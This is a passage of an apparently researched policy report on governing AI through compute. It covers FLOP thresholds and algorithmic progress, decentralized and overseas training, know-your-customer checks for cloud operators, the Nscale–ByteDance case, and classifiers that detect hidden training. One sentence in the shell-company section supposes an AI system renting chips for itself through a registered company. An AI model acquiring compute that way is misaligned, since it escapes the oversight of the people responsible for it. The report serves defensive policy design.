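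The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed to match an older model's abilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. This includes gains from post-training (the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text), which the older three-times estimate mostly leaves out. One commenter thought a factor of 16 to 26 was reasonable for the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but that the analysis overstated algorithmic progress itself.

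The disagreement is partly about statistics. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change an estimate by close to a factor of ten. The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study found a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that for tiny runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only 20-fold over the decade, or 1.35 times a year. If small runs benefit less, capabilities would spread to small, hidden clusters more slowly than the headline rates imply.

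Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP today, and the compute it requires falls by a factor of r each year. The time until it falls below a legal threshold T is:

years = log(10^26 / T) ÷ log(r)

The table uses the three thresholds that appear in the American bills.

| Threshold | If the requirement falls 3 times a year | If it falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | At once | At once |
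| 10^25 FLOP | 25 months | 15 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 months | 31 months |

If a threshold is set at the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model today, a slightly more efficient training run next month could produce one while staying below it. A threshold ten times lower gives protection for one or two years, or for less than seven months if efficiency improves at MIRI's fastest rate.

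The number of chips needed falls too. Today the run would use 100,000 H100-class chips for a month. In two years it would need about 11,000 at the slower rate and 2,800 at the faster one, so many more operators and customers could manage it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. It also warns that dangerous training would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that this kind of regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough. One H100-class chip can do about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. That would be enough to reach the capability in the example in about eight years at the slower rate and five at the faster one. I wouldn't rely heavily on a trend extended that far, especially given the evidence that small runs benefit less.

 

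Newer frontier models use more compute than earlier ones. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) counted three or four systems above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26 as of March 2024. The largest runs have since passed both levels. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more frontier runs, while it misses older capabilities that developers can now reach with less compute.

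Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from a few very large clusters for as long as extra compute keeps improving them. That is a good answer if the regulator wants to examine each new capability when it first appears, but it doesn't help much if the regulator wants to prevent anyone from having a particular capability. In that case the license provides time, perhaps a couple of years, to prepare defenses.

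### Reinforcement learning and compute spent at run time

A FLOP threshold also works less well when a model's abilities come from something other than one big training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can also improve a model after training by letting it use more compute on each question, either to reason at length or to produce many answers and choose the best. A model trained below the threshold could therefore perform like one trained above it.

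According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The run that a license targets may therefore use a fairly small share of a developer's compute. These figures don't show how much each use contributes to a model's ability.

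Operators keep some leverage over heavy run-time use because it also needs chips, which they can withhold. It is harder for them to recognize reinforcement learning, because it consists largely of generating text and can resemble ordinary service to customers. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 training run used four times as much compute to generate attempts at tasks as to update the model. An operator might still notice that a cluster generating so much text had few outside users.

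### Training across distant sites

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that a training run usually stays in one place because its chips need fast links to each other, but that power shortages now give developers a reason to spread out. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first.

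If one company runs all the sites, it can add up the FLOP and a license works much as before. The license is harder to enforce when a developer splits a run among several operators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a cash deposit to stay under a bank's reporting limit. If a developer divided a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three clouds, each would see only 4 × 10^25. A regulator could catch this only by requiring operators to report runs well below the threshold and combining the reports.

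Training over the ordinary internet is a bigger problem in principle, because thousands of small participants could contribute chips and there might be no operator worth licensing, but it is also much harder to do. With standard methods and a typical home upload speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). DiLoCo reduces how often sites must communicate by letting each one train its own copy of the model for many steps before they combine their changes. In its developers' tests, sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

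Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight is like cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI calculates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result, but this is a simple extrapolation because nobody had tried training across that many sites.

As of December 2025, the largest published pretraining runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as Grok 4. One of them, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion word fragments. Its sites trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronized for 7 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that such projects have mostly aimed to show that the method works rather than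 to maximize performance.

The compute used in internet training runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI still doubts that these runs will catch up this decade, because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. But they could cross a fixed legal threshold without catching up. Starting from 6 × 10^23 FLOP and growing 20-fold a year, an internet run would pass 10^26 FLOP in less than two years, though it is uncertain whether that growth can last. A network as powerful as Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project, at its peak could perform only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. One with as much investment as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

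### Data centers abroad

A country can most easily license data centers on its own territory, so the reach of a national license depends on where the chips are. The table combines four sources. Pilz and colleagues measured the performance of known AI supercomputers. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) added up companies' published plans for 2030. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the places where six large cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023 (*Compute North vs. Compute South*). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, counted frontier models by the country of the organization that released them.

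| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Planned AI data-center power, 2030 | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Cloud regions offering AI chips, 2023 | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| Cloud regions offering Nvidia's H100, 2023 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Frontier models released, 2025 | 41% | 48% | 10% |

American licensing would cover most of the world's known AI compute, which gives the United States a better starting point than any other country. China's low share of planned power may partly reflect what Chinese companies choose to publish. The last row fits poorly with the idea that compute determines who can build advanced models, since Chinese organizations released more of them than American ones did, with about a fifth of the computing capacity. However, the count weights a modest model the same as the largest,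 and Chinese developers may rent chips abroad.

Remote access makes the map less useful to a regulator, because a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it. The published plans include about 13 gigawatts outside the United States by 2030, enough for a dozen sites the size of New Carlisle. Nscale's existing site in Sines, Portugal, could perform 10^26 operations in roughly three months. A developer that failed to get an American license could try to rent computing capacity there. US export rules apply to some foreign data centers, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that enforcing a country's laws on computers abroad is difficult and that other governments may contest it.

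Countries that host computing clusters also have some power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state with neither major AI companies nor a large market could still set conditions on the clusters within its borders. Portugal, for example, could do this at the Sines data center site. Most countries could not, because they had no large public cloud sites in the 2023 count. A host with strict rules might also lose the business to a neighbor.

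### International monitoring

Cooperation among governments could close some of these gaps. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry of AI chips, in which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer and every chip would carry a unique identifier. Inspectors could then compare the chips at a site with the records and ask about any that were missing. The scheme takes advantage of the narrow supply chain, since a secret factory for advanced chips would be extremely hard to build. It is still unclear how to attach an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

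Other proposals would monitor or control how chips are used. Satellite images could help governments check each other's data centers, and chips could keep tamper-resistant logs that a developer would later show to inspectors. A more speculative idea is to require several parties to approve a large training run before the chips will start, much as some nuclear weapons need authorization from more than one person. Sastry and colleagues warn that anyone with a veto could block useful work as well as dangerous work. They also worry that a registry could help oppressive governments and that its information would attract spies.

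Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison doubted that arms control could work for AI as it had for nuclear weapons. They argued that weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, while AI is digital. The case for a chip registry partly answers this objection, because chips are physical even though models are not. But counting chips establishes only how much a country could train. An agreement about what it may train would also need logs or some other check on how the chips are used.

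Mueller, a skeptic whose views are discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, raises a broader objection. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This seems too strong for today's frontier runs, which use specialized chips in very large clusters, and most proposals would exempt everything smaller. The objection would become much more persuasive if training over the internet kept growing. The same paper suggests that frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade.

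A registry would also take time to become useful, because it would start with new chips and millions of unregistered ones already exist. Growth in computing capacity would shorten that time. Stanford HAI reports that global AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, chips made after the registry began would provide about 70% of capacity after one year and 90% after two, if every major manufacturer took part. Huawei, whose share is small but growing, would be the hardest to include without China's agreement.

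## Identifying the customer

Licensing operators helps most when a regulator can't easily reach the developer directly, such as when a foreign company rents chips remotely. An operator can't report or turn away such a customer without knowing who it is. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require operators to identify their customers.

### The check, step by step

Suppose an unfamiliar company asks to rent 10,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. An operator with a KYC duty would do roughly the following:

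1. Collect the company's legal name, registration papers, address, tax number and list of directors, and ask who will pay.
2. Verify the answers against sources the customer doesn't control, such as government company registries.
3. Trace the beneficial owners by following the shareholdings upward until they end in people. The usual American test counts anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. Someone with 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has an indirect share of 30%, and so counts.
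4. Rate the risk by comparing these names with sanctions and export-control lists, and by considering where the money comes from and how large the order is.
5. Keep records of what the customer submitted, how the operator checked it and how it settled any discrepancies.
6. Repeat the check when the owners change or the customer orders much more capacity.

If a customer is rated high risk, the operator might ask for more documents, watch the account more closely or tell the government instead of refusing service.

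Banks follow much the same steps, but they have far more customers to check and often less time. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that a frontier-scale order costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team well before the chips are available. Cloud companies may already check such customers to make sure they can pay. The customer should already have its ownership papers on hand, because its bank will have asked for them.

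The operator has to keep a running total of a customer's FLOP, because a training run accumulates them for weeks and the customer may add chips along the way. A bank can tell immediately that a cash deposit exceeds the $10,000 reporting limit. But the operator can cut off a customer partway through a run, whereas a bank that discovers a bad transfer has often already sent the money.

Banks also get help from an intergovernmental body, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for them, and from a network of 166 financial intelligence units, which share leads on money laundering. Compute providers had no equivalent of either when Egan and Heim wrote.

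### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require thorough checks only for AI work near the frontier. Compute providers would have to carry out these checks if they had enough sufficiently powerful chips for a customer to exceed a FLOP threshold. Their examples of such providers were Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. Any mix of chips would count if it could deliver enough FLOP, so the scheme doesn't depend on a list of chip models.

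They also left open the possibility of including hardware suppliers and companies that train on their own machines, but thought this would probably need new presidential authority. Companies that train on their own machines would monitor their own use and keep records.

The threshold would start at the compute used to train the leading models at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and would have covered only a handful of models. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, lowering it as training became more efficient or raising it if society got better at handling the risks.

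Operators could apply the threshold using billing records, because they charge by the chip-hour. An H100-class chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a customer with 10,000 chips would reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would reach around days 15 and 23. If the operator hadn't completed the checks by the time the customer reached the threshold, it would end access.

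Billing records cover everything the customer does with the chips, including failed experiments and serving finished models. Egan and Heim note that total use during development could be two to four times the compute of the training run. A customer could therefore exceed the threshold without training a covered model. This is a small problem if exceeding it only triggers an identity check, but it would be a serious one if it triggered a refusal.

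Operators would also report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The clearest matches are customers on the American sanctions list or the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that suppliers need a license to sell certain American goods. Other signs require judgment, such as directors with posts at research institutions in a country of concern, large data flows to that country, or money of unclear origin. Egan and Heim would also flag requests for much more compute than the leading models had needed. OpenAI and Anthropic would have fit that description before training many of their flagship models, so a report would often mean only that a company deserved attention. A report would not end the contract, but the government could order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that violated the scheme.

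The proposal was partly a response to a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 that aimed to stop users in China from accessing export-controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because providers can measure remote access as well as end it, so the government could permit small uses and stop large ones. They also thought a ban would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to build or find alternatives.

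One proposal, narrower than a ban on all Chinese customers, would require an export license before a provider gave above-threshold compute to an organization on the Entity List. Chinese companies not on the list could keep renting while the government learned from know-your-customer (KYC) reports which of them posed a risk. The government would have to act early, because cutting off access stops further training but doesn't retrieve a model that the customer has already downloaded.

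Identification also helps with customers who split a project among several clouds, since nobody can add up the parts without knowing that they belong to the same customer. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information, but warned that antitrust law might restrict this among competitors. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

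### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The federal government was already working on a broader duty. On January 29, 2024, the Department of Commerce published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), based on two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump ordered Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's order of October 2023 added checks by foreign resellers and reports on foreign customers' AI training.

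The concern about hackers explains why the proposal covered so many more accounts than Egan and Heim's scheme.

| | Egan and Heim | Department of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Providers with enough chips to pass the threshold | All American IaaS providers and resellers, plus foreign resellers of their services |
| Smallest account covered | One approaching the compute of a frontier training run | Any account, including a free trial |
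| Whose identity they verify | American and foreign customers | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners |
| Details collected | Company papers, directors, and owners' home addresses and identity numbers | Name, address, payment source, email, telephone and internet addresses |
| Records | Decisions to provide or deny large amounts of compute | Identity evidence and checks, for two years after the account closes or was last used |

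Each provider would write its own customer identification program, suited to its products and risks. The provider would have to use documents or other evidence to form a "reasonable belief" about the true identity of each foreign customer and beneficial owner. The program would also set out when the provider would refuse to open an account, monitor it more closely or close it if verification failed. Every year the provider would certify that it had updated the program and tell Commerce how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

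Commerce could inspect a program and point out shortcomings, but it only asked for comments on whether to approve programs in advance. A provider could sell computing without prior permission, so the proposal was not a data-center license. Providers that broke the rules would face civil or criminal penalties.

American resellers would count as providers and run their own checks. Foreign resellers would have to meet the same standards, and their American suppliers would be responsible for making sure they did. If Commerce asked for a foreign reseller's program, the supplier would have 10 days to hand over a copy. If there was evidence that the reseller wasn't following its program, the supplier would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce estimated that the rule could affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes every American telecommunications reseller,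 most of which probably don't resell IaaS.

The proposal excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. A customer could avoid the checks in an obvious way, by renting from an American provider's subsidiary abroad.

A provider would also have to report when a foreign customer used its service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identifying details. Commerce planned to publish separately the technical conditions that would make a model subject to reporting, possibly including a compute threshold. A provider would count as knowing about a training run if it was aware of a high probability that one was happening, or if it deliberately avoided finding out, for example by refusing to look at its own usage records.

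Providers could apply for exemptions from the identification rules for themselves, for a type of account or for a particular foreign reseller. They would have to show that they followed good security practices to deter abuse. After an investigation, Commerce could also take "special measures" to ban or restrict accounts linked to a particular foreign person or country.

The proposal seems to have stalled. Comments closed in April 2024, and the i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wrote of "grave concerns". As of February 2026, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated record of the proposal, listed no final rule, though this is weak evidence because an automated index can miss things. The revocation of Biden's order also removed the stated basis for the parts on foreign resellers and AI training, but the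 basic identity check still rested on Trump's 2021 order. In November 2026 the government imposed customer checks through export controls instead.

### A ByteDance subsidiary in Norway

In *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, Dina (2026) compared the stock-market filings of Nscale, a British neocloud, with a Financial Times investigation. The prospectus did not name Nscale's largest customer. A $105 million loan agreement, filed as a supporting document, mentioned a cloud contract with Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company. The loan financed 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway. Neither document mentioned ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but the Financial Times reported that Spring was a ByteDance subsidiary, which used the site to access chips it could not buy in China.

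A company registry check alone would have found only a customer from Singapore. Nscale evidently went further and had an outside firm investigate both Spring and ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The lender, Macquarie, also required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might break American export rules.

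Nscale therefore knew who its customer was and rented out the chips anyway. The Financial Times reported that the arrangement was legal. An identity check doesn't affect a contract like this unless another rule specifies which customers the operator must refuse. It also doesn't make the customer's identity public. The connection became public because Nscale wanted to sell shares in New York and had to file the loan agreement. A company that stayed private would not have had to file it.

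Both American proposals may fail to identify a customer's parent company because they define a beneficial owner as an individual. A large company with many shareholders may have nobody who owns 25%, so an operator could list a few executives with substantial control without recording that the group's headquarters are in China. A statute could fix this by requiring the customer to name its ultimate parent company and the country where that parent is based.

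The Commerce proposal probably wouldn't have applied, because a British company supplied chips in Norway. Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered Nscale only if Britain or Norway had adopted it too. A threshold of 10^25 operations might have worked, however. If a B200 does a little more than twice the work of an H100-class chip, the Glomfjord cluster, running at 40% of peak, could perform 10^25 operations in about two months but would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26. A check triggered at 10^26 could therefore have missed the contract for most of its first two years.

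Nscale's Chinese business appears larger than the Norwegian contract suggested. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report of agreements for at least 30 megawatts, including about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for Tencent in Indonesia. Reuters said in *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA* that it could not immediately verify the report. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, relays a Bloomberg report that the new export rule requires Nscale to apply for an American license to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland.

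### Shell companies, resellers and hired developers

Spring's parent was fairly easy to find, but the owner of a shell company set up to hide ownership is harder to identify. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% line, and the operator would have to work out whether any of them had substantial control. The real owner could also pay someone else to hold the shares.

The Department of Commerce proposal was also weak against shell companies registered in the United States. Providers would collect details from every customer, but they would not have to verify an account opened by an American company unless it had a foreign beneficial owner. A dishonest customer could avoid verification by claiming that all its owners were American. Commerce asked whether the details collected would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

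Egan and Heim expected a new federal register of company owners to help, although they thought malicious customers would keep trying to hide. The Treasury exempted American companies from that register in March 2025. Egan and Heim also suggested government spot checks, which are more practical for cloud computing than for banking because so few customers rent compute on the scale needed for frontier training. A three-month-old company that orders 10,000 chips should attract attention, although some legitimate AI start-ups also have large budgets and no products. Egan and Heim wanted the checks to establish that every customer was a legitimate legal entity, to stop an AI system from renting chips for itself. A system that controlled a properly registered shell company might still pass.

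A reseller, or a hyperscaler that passes on rented capacity, can stand between the operator and the developer, and there may be several resellers in a row. Commerce would have required foreign resellers to run their own checks, but a reseller's supplier might not learn that those checks were poor until something went wrong. The reseller also has a reason not to check too closely, because it loses a sale if it finds a problem.

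A stricter rule could require resellers to pass the final customer's name up the supply chain for any order near the threshold. Egan and Heim make a related proposal, that providers investigate subletting where relevant. Resellers would probably object because their supplier could use the names to poach their customers. They could instead send the names to the regulator, which would then tell the operator whether to go ahead.

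Ownership checks are least useful when a legitimate company trains a model for somebody else. Suppose an American engineering firm with well-known American owners rents 10,000 chips, trains a model under contract and sends the weights to a client abroad. The firm answers every question about its identity truthfully, and it isn't a reseller because it sells a model rather than computing time. The check identifies the firm's owners as the beneficial owners, even though the client will have the model.

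The payment trail might reveal the client. Commerce would have required information on the source of payment, and Egan and Heim would flag unclear funding and large data transfers to a country of concern. None of these signs is conclusive, since clients often pay in advance and engineering firms have honest reasons to send data abroad. A more direct approach would be to make the customer declare whom it is training the model for and who will receive the weights, with penalties for lying. The operator would record the answer, but confirming it would require an audit of the customer.

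### What the chips are for

A careful operator can establish whether a customer legally exists, whether its name is on a government list and who pays the bill. With more effort, it can often identify the owners, though with less certainty. But it cannot learn from any of this what the customer will do with the chips. ByteDance could use 2,304 B200s to recommend videos, serve a chatbot or train a new model, and its corporate records would be the same in each case.

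Egan and Heim propose that operators ask customers to briefly describe their purpose, but acknowledge that the description is difficult to verify. Some providers offer confidential computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

An operator can still compare the customer's description with the order. It knows how many chips the customer wants, how to connect them and how long they will run, all of which tend to differ between training and serving a model. Later it can check whether the customer's use matches the description. If a customer said it would serve a chatbot but then ran every chip as one tightly linked cluster for two months, the operator would have reason to ask questions.

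Macquarie's terms for Nscale seem to work in a similar way. The bank had a commercial reason to insist on them, because Spring provided $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue in 2025, and an export violation could have ended that income. But an anomaly in the usage data would show only that the work had changed, not whether the new model was for video recommendations or military planning. If Nscale asked, it would again have to rely on Spring's answer.

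## Reporting large training runs

Identity checks can show who is renting a cluster, but not what the customer does with it. A reporting duty would require the operator to tell a regulator when a customer carries out, or could carry out, a training run above some number of FLOP. The operator can estimate fairly easily from its own records how much compute a customer used, but it is harder to show that the compute was used for training.

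### The arithmetic of a run

The formula from the first section also gives the number of chips a run needs:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, each chip would do about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need roughly 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

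Utilization varies because chips often wait for data or for one another. Peak speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The table shows how many chips a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs under different assumptions.

| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
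|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58,000 | 29,000 |
| 30% | 39,000 | 19,000 |
| 40% | 29,000 | 14,500 |
| 50% | 23,000 | 11,600 |

Published estimates differ partly because they assume different peak speeds for the same chip. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, which implies a peak close to 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. At a peak of 10^15, the same run would need only about 38,000 chips.

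An operator has to estimate a run's total compute from its billing records. These show the number of chips and hours, but the operator has to estimate precision and utilization. A bill for 29,000 chips over 100 days could represent 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilization with 16-bit numbers, or five times as much at 50% with 8-bit numbers. A reporting rule would need to specify which assumptions to use. Otherwise two operators could host identical runs and only one would file a report.

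### Reporting before or after the fact

Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting and describe two ways to do it. A theoretical estimate uses the chips the customer has rented, their peak speed and an assumed utilization. An empirical estimate uses measurements, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed, the data moving in and out of its memory, or its power consumption. Power is a rough guide because it doesn't rise in strict proportion to the work done.

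How a rule counts computation affects when the regulator learns of a training run. When the customer signs the contract, the operator can calculate that 29,000 chips at full speed could do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. It could therefore file a report before training starts. If the rule instead counted chip-hours as they accumulated and assumed full speed with 16-bit numbers, the count would reach 10^26 FLOP on day 40. If the operator waited until it had measured 10^26 FLOP, it would file on day 100, when the run was over.

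A regulator that wants time to respond needs reports based on capacity, even though some will concern customers who never train a large model. Measurements of compute use are more useful for checking the developer's own report later. If the operator measured 10^26 FLOP and the developer reported 5 × 10^25, the gap might come from failed runs and experiments, or the developer might have lied. Even a careful measurement gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the compute for something else.

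### What operators already record

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose four roles for companies that supply compute. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store information about customers and their compute use. As verifiers, they would check this use against what customers had declared. As enforcers, they would restrict access for customers who broke the rules.

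Reporting can be a separate duty from record-keeping. An operator could automatically report the largest training runs but keep most of its records to itself, releasing them only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation. The government would then hold much less information about ordinary customers.

Operators already have most of the necessary data. The table summarizes what Heim and colleagues learned from privacy policies and from interviews with cloud companies.

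| Data | Do operators collect it? | Main use | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Identifying the customer | Yes, with false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Setting an upper limit on FLOP | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Estimating FLOP and recognizing training | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
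| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Estimating FLOP and recognizing training | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and model settings | No | Checking what the model is and how the customer trained it | Not applicable |

The service an operator sells also affects what it can measure. With a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, so the operator may not get readings from inside it. The operator still controls the network and knows how many chips it has rented out.

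Heim and colleagues rate record keeping as "highly feasible" and compute accounting as feasible for large jobs, but they think identity checks and workload classification are only likely to be feasible. They also suggest that governments might license compute suppliers, much as they license operators of critical infrastructure, and carry out spot checks. A license would give the operator a reason to report accurately, since it could lose its business by hiding a run.

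This incentive is weaker when the operator and the developer are the same company or close partners, so Heim and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny in those cases, such as direct inspections and whistleblower protections.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means judging from usage data whether rented chips are training a model, running one (inference) or doing something else. It is possible because training involves steps that inference doesn't. Both use a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors, and an optimizer update, which changes the parameters.

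The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. This explains the rule of thumb in the first section that training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between the chips and little traffic to the outside internet. A chatbot service would look different because it constantly exchanges messages with users and is busier at some hours than others.

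Under one proposal, an operator would first list the few hardware setups it sells that could train a frontier model. It would collect examples of known jobs on those setups and use them to write rules or train a classifier. It would then ask each large customer to declare what they were running and compare the declaration with the classifier's result. If the two disagreed or the result was uncertain, the operator would usually ask the customer about it before anyone told the regulator.

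The early evidence was encouraging but limited. Classifiers trained on records from a university supercomputer could tell apart AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more standard software and fewer kinds of hardware than in a commercial cloud. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer.

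Newer classifiers do somewhat better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine basic readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The readings don't reveal the customer's code or data, and collecting them doesn't slow the job. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

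That false-positive rate would still cause problems if hidden training is rare. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 jobs that customers say are not training, and 10 of them are. The classifier would flag about 10 real cases and 30 innocent ones, so three out of four flags would be wrong. The operator could require more confidence before flagging a job, but would then miss more training. As Rahman and Tajdari point out, a regulator looking for secret training would probably want a sensitive setting, while a cloud company would prefer one that rarely flags legitimate customers. If a rule left the choice to operators, they would probably choose the less sensitive setting.

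The tests were also small, using at most eight chips at a time. A run on 29,000 chips might be easier to recognize because its network traffic and size would provide additional evidence, but these results don't establish that.

Readings from a chip's own software also require trust in whoever controls the machine. A cloud company can usually trust readings from its own systems, but a regulator inspecting a developer's private cluster can't be sure the developer hasn't forged them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a sensor that a regulator could own. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. From 930 recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97%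 accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered. The optimizer update was especially recognizable because the chip mostly moves data during that step and draws less power.

This method requires physical access to the hardware and probably a continuing presence at the site. It has been tried on only one chip. Classifiers in both studies did worse when someone deliberately disguised training, though disguising it tends to slow it down.

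*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a third source of evidence, for cases where a regulator trusts neither the computer nor the chip. The method measures how quickly a chip responds to test computations and memory requests, since a busy chip takes longer. These measurements can provide statistical evidence that a chip is in heavy use, but they don't record the work it is doing.

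Classifiers will also need regular updates. The patterns they rely on depend on the design of models and chips, both of which change quickly.

### Checking more without seeing the data

Classification can't establish which data a developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might eventually help. In confidential computing, the customer's work runs inside a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, and the hardware can sign a statement about the software running there. A developer could use such statements to prove that it ran a required test without revealing its model.

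In 2024 nobody had fully validated a method for developers to prove their claims about large training runs. Such a method would work best for developers who want to prove their claims. A developer with something to hide could decline to use it, unless the law required such proof from anyone renting a large cluster.

Proving that chips were not put to a prohibited use is harder still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed chip design that would let a developer show this by accounting for all of a chip's operations. The design was still at an early stage in 2026.

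### The thresholds so far

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set two reporting thresholds. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters had to report the existence, location and capacity of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

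The order and the later Romney-led bill used the same two thresholds, so both had the same gap between them. The 29,000 chips in the example could complete a reportable run in 100 days, even though their combined peak is less than a third of the cluster threshold. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the cluster threshold would miss some sites able to train frontier models, but thought it would still identify the most important companies.

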